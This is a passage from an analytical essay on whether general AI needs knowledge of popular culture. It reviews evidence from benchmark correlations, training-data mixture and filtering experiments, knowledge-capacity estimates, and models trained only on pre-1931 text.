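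Krakauer suggests that the new factor separates "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". If so, reasoning and knowledge have started to vary separately across models, which would fit the results for gpt-oss-20b. However, the tests he classes as recall include arithmetic word problems and programming, which aren't obviously tests of recall. The new factor may instead have appeared because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on the easier tests, so those tests no longer showed much difference between them.

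The benchmarks cover academic subjects, mathematics, programming and common sense, but none separately measures knowledge of films, music or celebrities. A model's knowledge of songs might correlate strongly with the general factor or hardly at all. Researchers could test this by giving the same models a quiz like Mosolova and Seddah's and adding the results to the analysis.

### Why these comparisons can mislead

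As in people, a link between cultural knowledge and reasoning in models wouldn't show that one helps the other. Model size could explain both. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on their questions rises clearly with the number of parameters. A fair comparison would need models of the same size, as in the Qwen case, and preferably with the same amount of training.

Newer models also tend to beat older ones at everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation on each of five benchmarks. Removing this trend lowered the share of variation explained by the main factor from 90% to 77%. Companies also train their models on much the same internet text, which may by itself give the models similar strengths.

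Some rankings of models' overall ability partly measure knowledge. As Raschka explains, AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models overall. A model that knows more therefore ranks higher on that index even if it reasons no better. Despite its poor AA-Omniscience score, gpt-oss-120b did well on the 2025 version of the index, which didn't include that test.

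Comparisons of small and large models can also make knowledge look less important than it may be, because companies often train small models on text that larger models wrote. If the transfer argument is right, the large model may have learned from novels, gossip and film reviews how people explain things and what they usually mean. The small model could then pick up some of that skill from the large model's clear worked examples, without having the cultural knowledge itself.

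A small model that could do every job but couldn't name a single film would refute the claim that an AGI must know popular culture, however its developers had trained it. It wouldn't refute the transfer argument, because its teacher model might have needed to learn about films. No existing model comes close to fitting this description, and even Phi 3 knew the cast of *Friends*.

Not every weakness of a model like gpt-oss-20b comes from missing knowledge. Small models have less capacity for everything, and their developers may have concentrated on a few benchmarks. If gpt-oss-20b writes a poor story about a sitcom, the cause could be missing knowledge of the sitcom, the model's small size or too little training on fiction. Giving the model an accurate account of the show first would help to distinguish these causes, as the cultural notes did for memes.

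### The mathematics results of 2026

AI systems solved several well-known mathematical problems in 2026, and at least some of the work came from broad, general-purpose models. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* discusses a counterexample, found with Anthropic's Fable model, that disproved a long-standing conjecture in algebra. A later version of Fable now has the highest score on AA-Omniscience. If a narrow system had solved these problems, that would be the best evidence so far that first-rate reasoning doesn't need knowledge of popular culture.

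*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with human experts at choosing experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. It is also a general-purpose model that people use for many kinds of office work.

For other results, outsiders can't tell how broad the system's knowledge was. The model that disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was internal to OpenAI, so nobody outside the company could test its knowledge of films. Even if such a model could answer questions about thousands of films, its success wouldn't show that this knowledge helped.

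These results give little support to either side, because they come from systems that may have had both broad knowledge and strong reasoning, and nobody has published a version of the same system without the broad knowledge. A narrow system that matched these results would show that research mathematics doesn't require knowledge of popular culture, which few people dispute, but it wouldn't show whether the same system could write a sitcom.

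## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

The most direct test of the transfer argument is to compare models that differ only in their training text. Nobody seems to have done this by removing only popular culture, but several experiments come close. Small models trained on far fewer pages about entertainment do better at school science and slightly worse on questions about everyday situations. Adding other everyday text seems to restore performance on those questions.

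### Removing one source at a time

In an early set of experiments, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They trained nine of these on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources, leaving out one kind of text each time. They then trained the nine models further, all in the same way, to answer questions and tested them on 27 sets of questions. The table compares each of the nine with a model trained on the whole Pile.

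| Text removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score | Change on commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 27% | −4.8 | −8.0 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −6.5 |
| OpenWeb (another set of web pages) | 7% | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.9 |
| Legal text | 9% | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −4.4 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | −5.8 |
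| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| Social media and chat | 1% | +0.4 | −3.5 |

Longpre and colleagues concluded that variety in training data matters more than quantity. Books were a much smaller part of the Pile than code, but removing them hurt performance far more. Removing Common Crawl even lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9, while removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2.

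This gives the transfer argument some support, because general web pages and books contain a lot of popular culture. But they also contain recipes, news and travel advice, and the experiment can't show which of these helped. The commonsense results also look suspicious, because scores fell whatever the researchers removed, including medical papers, which are an unlikely source of common sense. The researchers compared all the other models with the same one, so if that model happened to do well on these questions, the others would all look worse. The tests covered only question answering, not coding or planning.

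### Sorting the web by topic

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating popular culture. The researchers had a large language model label a sample of web pages by topic, trained a small model on those labels, and used it to sort 200 billion tokens of text into 24 topics. Entertainment, which covers music, films, television, celebrities, humour and nightlife, was the largest, at 8.1%. Sports and fitness made up another 7.3% and games 3.0%.

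To find out which topics were useful, they trained 512 models with 50 million parameters each on different random mixtures. They measured how well each model predicted the right answers on two tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. HellaSwag asks what happens next in a description of an ordinary activity. They then fitted a statistical model to the results to predict the best mixture. Finally, they trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens, using either the predicted best mixture or the web's natural one.

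The mixture recommended for both tests reduced entertainment's share from 8.1% to 3.7% and raised science and technology's from 4.1% to 25.5%. The average score on nine tests rose from 51.6% to 53.7%. Most of the gain came from school science, where the score on the easier of two question sets rose from 62.2% to 70.3%. The score on Social IQa, a test about social situations, fell from 49.9% to 47.8%. The HellaSwag score also fell slightly, although the mixture was partly designed to improve it, which shows that predictions from tiny models can be wrong.

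In the mixture for the MMLU alone, the method kept entertainment at 6.2% but cut sport from 7.3% to 0.1%. Entertainment pages may therefore have helped somewhat with academic questions, or at least done little harm, though Wettig and colleagues warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise.

For HellaSwag, the method raised the share of sport to 12.3% and of home and hobbies from 5.9% to 16.5%, while cutting entertainment to 5.6%. This result is the closest of those here to a measured benefit from popular culture. But it has the same limit as the baseball experiment, because HellaSwag is itself about activities.

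Researchers have since improved the method without changing its aim. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, using the same 24 topics, and judged them on 52 tests of mathematics, code and commonsense questions. In a larger version with 64 kinds of text, their best mixture matched the natural mixture's performance in a third as many training steps. They used the basic method to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *LinMix* (October 2026) chooses mixtures for their performance on school science, HellaSwag, PIQA (a test of physical common sense) and the prediction of a separate collection of text.

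The mixture of training data that a developer selects as best is best only for the tests used to choose it. If those tests cover mathematics, code and common sense, the selection method will keep pages about films only if they improve scores on those tests, and a model's ability to recognize a song won't count.

### Filters for educational text

Many developers score each page for quality and keep the best ones, rather than choosing topics. For the FineWeb-Edu filter, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rated sample pages for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to imitate its ratings. The smaller model uses so little compute that it can score an enormous number of pages.

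This filter has no rule against popular culture, but it keeps little of it because text such as a film review rarely resembles a lesson. When Wettig and colleagues applied it to their collection, entertainment fell from 8.1% of the text to 1.6%, sport from 7.3% to 1.5%, and games from 3.0% to 0.6%. They also tried the DCLM project's filter, which favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Popular culture's share of the text that filter kept was nearly as large as its share of the unfiltered web. The table shows the results for models with 1.4 billion parameters.

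| | No quality filter | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text on entertainment, sport and games | 18.4% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| School science, easier questions | 62.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| School science, harder questions | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
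| Social IQa (social situations) | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Average of all nine tests | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |

The FineWeb-Edu filter raised academic scores but lowered all three scores for everyday situations. The DCLM filter raised academic scores almost as much and improved two of the three everyday scores. So a developer can get most of the benefit of filtering without removing popular culture. The entertainment pages may not have caused the DCLM model's better results, because the two filters also chose different pages within each topic.

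Wettig and colleagues separated these effects by picking pages at random but in the same topic proportions as FineWeb-Edu. This produced only 29% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain. When they also matched the proportions of formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, they got 84%. Cutting entertainment as a topic can therefore explain only a small part of the filter's gain.

The losses on everyday situations could also be repaired. When the researchers used FineWeb-Edu to choose pages within each topic but set the proportions of topics with their recommended mixture, HellaSwag rose from 56.0% to 62.5% and Social IQa from 47.9% to 49.4%. That mixture contains somewhat more entertainment than FineWeb-Edu keeps, but it also contains over three times as much text on home and hobbies and three times as many tutorials, so the gains could easily have come from those rather than from entertainment.

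None of the nine tests is about popular culture, so they don't measure how much knowledge of films and songs FineWeb-Edu removes. But the filtered model became worse at predicting ordinary web pages, which suggests that the loss was substantial. A company could unintentionally remove this knowledge from its model by choosing pages that look educational. phil111 suspected something like this of Alibaba, but these experiments don't show how Alibaba filtered its text.

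Microsoft's Phi models take the same idea further by adding lessons written by other models. For the first one, in 2023, Microsoft had GPT-4 rate samples of code for their value to a student, trained a classifier to find similar samples, and had GPT-3.5 write textbooks and exercises. The resulting model was good at coding for its size, 1.3 billion parameters. Microsoft's report on Phi-3 gives the result of a Premier League football match as an example of information to leave out of a small model, to save capacity for reasoning. It also says that the model is weak on trivia and that a search engine could fix this. But it's unclear from the Phi models whether leaving out football helped, since their training text also had clearer explanations than most web pages.

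### How much room the facts take up

The capacity saved by leaving football results out of the training data depends on how much room each fact takes up. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing people with random birthdays, home towns and employers. A model can't guess random facts, so the researchers could calculate how much information it had stored.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured stored knowledge in bits. Picking one of *D* equally likely answers takes log₂ *D* bits, so a birth city from a list of 200 takes about 7.6 bits, and a birth date from a list of 67,200 takes about 16. In their experiments, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than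 the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

The same method gives a rough cost for popular culture. Suppose a model has to know a million films, series, songs and games, with ten facts about each, such as who directed or sang it. If each answer is one of a million possible people, places or dates, it takes about 20 bits. The model also has to know the titles and the people's names, so the calculation allows 50 bits each for a million titles and a million names. The total is

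10,000,000 × 20 + 2,000,000 × 50 = 300 million bits.

That is far more than phil111 asks for. A smaller set, closer to what many people know, might contain 50,000 works with ten facts each and 50,000 people, which would take 15 million bits at the same rates. The table assumes the lower capacity of 1 bit per parameter, so a model that had seen each fact 1,000 times would need half as many parameters to store them.

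| Facts stored | Share of a model with 1 billion parameters | With 8 billion | With 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (popular works) | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.0015% |
| 10 million (including obscure works) | 30% | 3.8% | 0.03% |

Knowledge of entertainment and popular culture takes up negligible space in a very large model. In a model with 1 billion parameters, knowledge of obscure works would take up a lot of space, but popular ones would still take up very little.

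Estimates of capacity vary with the method. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter using random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 with a different set-up. At those rates, a model would need between about 83 million and 380 million parameters to store the 10 million facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need far more, about a trillion parameters, to memorize all of Wikidata, a huge public database of facts on every subject.

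The small Liquid model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with a similar design, which used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and found that this reduced their capacity by a factor of only 1.3. The Liquid model therefore probably had room for the well-known characters it got wrong, and phil111 seems to be right that the gap came from how the company trained it. People who run such models at home may also lose some facts to compression. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, compressing a model to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to make it fit on a home computer, cut its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

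Junk text can reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores, which is a better argument for filtering than lack of room. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Celebrity gossip may be junk to someone who wants a chemistry model. But the loss shrank when the useful facts appeared more often, and it fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 when the researchers put a marker in front of the useful text. A developer could similarly label each page with its website instead of removing the gossip.

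The calculation covers only facts that fit in a database, so it doesn't estimate how much capacity a model needs to learn what makes a *Friends* script funny.

### Removing one subject on purpose

Safety researchers remove text from training data because they want models that lack dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, but are otherwise just as able. Their experiments therefore test whether removing text on one subject leaves a model's other abilities intact.

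Removing popular culture from training data is harder than deleting the pages labeled as popular culture. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The paper argues that models can learn a subject from short passages inside documents about other things, so removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. Popular culture would be at least as hard to remove as medicine, because people put film quotes in programming forums and football metaphors in business reports.

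*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained models on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology in one experiment and of military topics in another. It measured how well the models predicted articles on the removed subject, on related subjects (history, biography and transport, in the military case) and on everything else. It compared weak and strict filters with a method that concentrates the unwanted knowledge in particular parameters and then deletes them. This method removed more of the subject than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it made training less efficient. Some loss is to be expected, since an article about a war also teaches history. Predicting Wikipedia articles tests knowledge, so these results don't show whether reasoning suffered.

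*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) is more relevant to a developer that leaves out a subject and later decides to include it. The researchers withheld particular subjects, including capital cities and the programming language Rust, from models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models learned these subjects later than usual, but when the researchers restored the missing text, the models caught up using only a few per cent of the text on the subject that a model starting from nothing would need.

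If popular culture works the same way, a developer could train a general model first and teach it about films and songs afterwards with little extra training. The proposal to give the Liquid model an extra 100 million tokens about popular culture would then be more plausible. This would also fit Chollet's view of intelligence, since an able model would pick up the subject quickly. However, a sense of what audiences find funny may take longer to learn than capital cities, which are a short list of facts.

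### Models trained only on old text

Several people have built models trained only on old books, which might seem the ideal test. Trip Venturella released one of them, Mr. Chatterbox, in March 2026. It has 340 million parameters and was trained on 28,035 British books published between 1837 and 1899.

Mr. Chatterbox is a poor conversationalist. In *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, Willison (2026) calls it "pretty terrible" and reports that it was hard to get a useful answer from it. The likely reason is that it was trained on too little text. Its books contain about 2.9 billion tokens, while a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter suggests about 7 billion. Willison guesses that a useful model would need at least four times as much text as this one had. Venturella also had to use conversations written by modern models to teach it to chat, so it isn't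 purely Victorian.

Larger efforts followed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several, including Ranke-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on English text published up to 1913 and compared it with other models. Random guessing would score about 25% on both tests in the table.

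| Model | Latest text | Parameters | School science, easier questions | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

The historical models did badly for their size, but they had far less text to learn from. TypewriterLM had 54 billion tokens and went through them more than twice. The historical models also had to answer questions in modern English. Luo and colleagues tested how much the language mattered by selecting HellaSwag questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and rewriting them in the style of an earlier century. TypewriterLM improved from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. talkie scored 52.3%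 on the rewritten questions, close to Qwen's score. Much of the apparent gap in common sense between talkie and Qwen therefore came from how familiar each model was with the language of the questions.

talkie also has the best comparison. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and built a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, trained on web pages. The twin did better on average, especially on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. On language understanding and numeracy, the two models performed similarly.

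This result is more impressive because talkie's text was full of scanning errors. In separate tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Cleaning up the scans raised this to 70%. If talkie understands language about as well as its twin despite this handicap, the last 90 years of popular culture can't be essential for that ability, at least for models of this size.

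However, talkie's training data did include popular culture. It contained novels, newspapers and magazines, which by 1930 were full of film stars, jazz and baseball. The comparison therefore tests only whether a model needs today's popular culture. Like the example of Isaac Newton, it suggests that general intelligence does not. Some later text also slipped into the training data, so talkie can give a few details about the Second World War.

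The comparison is also weak evidence about harder tasks. Given examples of Python programs, talkie could write only very simple ones, such as one-line functions or small changes to an example, and did much worse than models trained on the web. But its training text contained no modern code, so the lack of modern popular culture is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Whether other text would do as well

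Longpre and colleagues found that varied training text helps, and few developers would disagree. But the transfer argument holds only if popular culture also provides something that a model couldn't get as easily from advice columns, local news, family forums and instruction manuals.

The experiments give little reason to think that artificial general intelligence needs broad knowledge of entertainment and popular culture. The clearest hint that it does is that Social IQa scores fell by about two points with each of the recommended topic mixture and FineWeb-Edu, the two cases with much less entertainment. The transfer argument would predict such a drop, but the drop is small, and most of it disappeared when the researchers combined the filter with a mixture that had much more everyday text and still less than half the usual amount of entertainment.

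Even for media work, a model can be trained on too much of the relevant text. *Reading the News* (2026) gave an existing model with 3 billion parameters extra training on Swedish journalism. Training on news articles alone made the model worse at newsroom tasks. The best mixture tested combined news with code, English and general Swedish text. The general Swedish text also improved the model's score on a quiz, possibly because that text included Wikipedia. These results may not apply to training a model from scratch, because forgetting is a particular danger when a finished model is given extra training.

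*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, supports the same conclusion. Recent reasoning models scored above 90% on its knowledge and fill-in-the-blank questions, while talkie was not especially strong, even though it was trained only on old text. But talkie beat GPT-4o and the other open-weight models at writing passages that could have appeared at a given time. For most of these tasks, a modern model's advantages in size, breadth and later training seem to matter more than training only on text from the right period. The comparison isn't controlled, though, so it can't show which advantage matters.

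The existing experiments may also have varied the wrong property of the training data. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) notes that studies of training mixtures have looked at topic, quality and format but not at narrative. Most versions of the transfer argument are about stories, which can appear on web pages about any topic. Wettig and colleagues' entertainment category also includes many pages without stories, such as cast lists and concert dates. Removing that category could still leave millions of stories about illness, travel and family arguments in the training data.

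A proper test would need at least three models with the same design, computing and amount of training text. The first would train on ordinary web text. For the second, researchers would replace text about films, music, games, sport and celebrities with more textbooks and code, and for the third, with everyday text about people who aren't famous. After giving all three the same further training in reasoning and tool use, researchers would compare them on coding, planning, negotiation and comic writing, providing notes to explain any references the models didn't know. If the third model matched the first, popular culture would have no special value for these abilities. If the second also matched the first, textbooks and code could replace the everyday text too.

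No one seems to have published such a test on a model of any size, including a frontier model. The largest controlled comparison here involves 13 billion parameters, while Karpathy put the leading models of 2025 at roughly a trillion. Wettig and colleagues say they are uncertain how well their results carry over to other sizes. Their models scored barely above chance on the MMLU, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether training on novels helps a model run a week-long project. In a larger model, cultural facts would compete less for space, but the model might also gain less from them if general ability can make up for missing text, as it did with Rust and capital cities.
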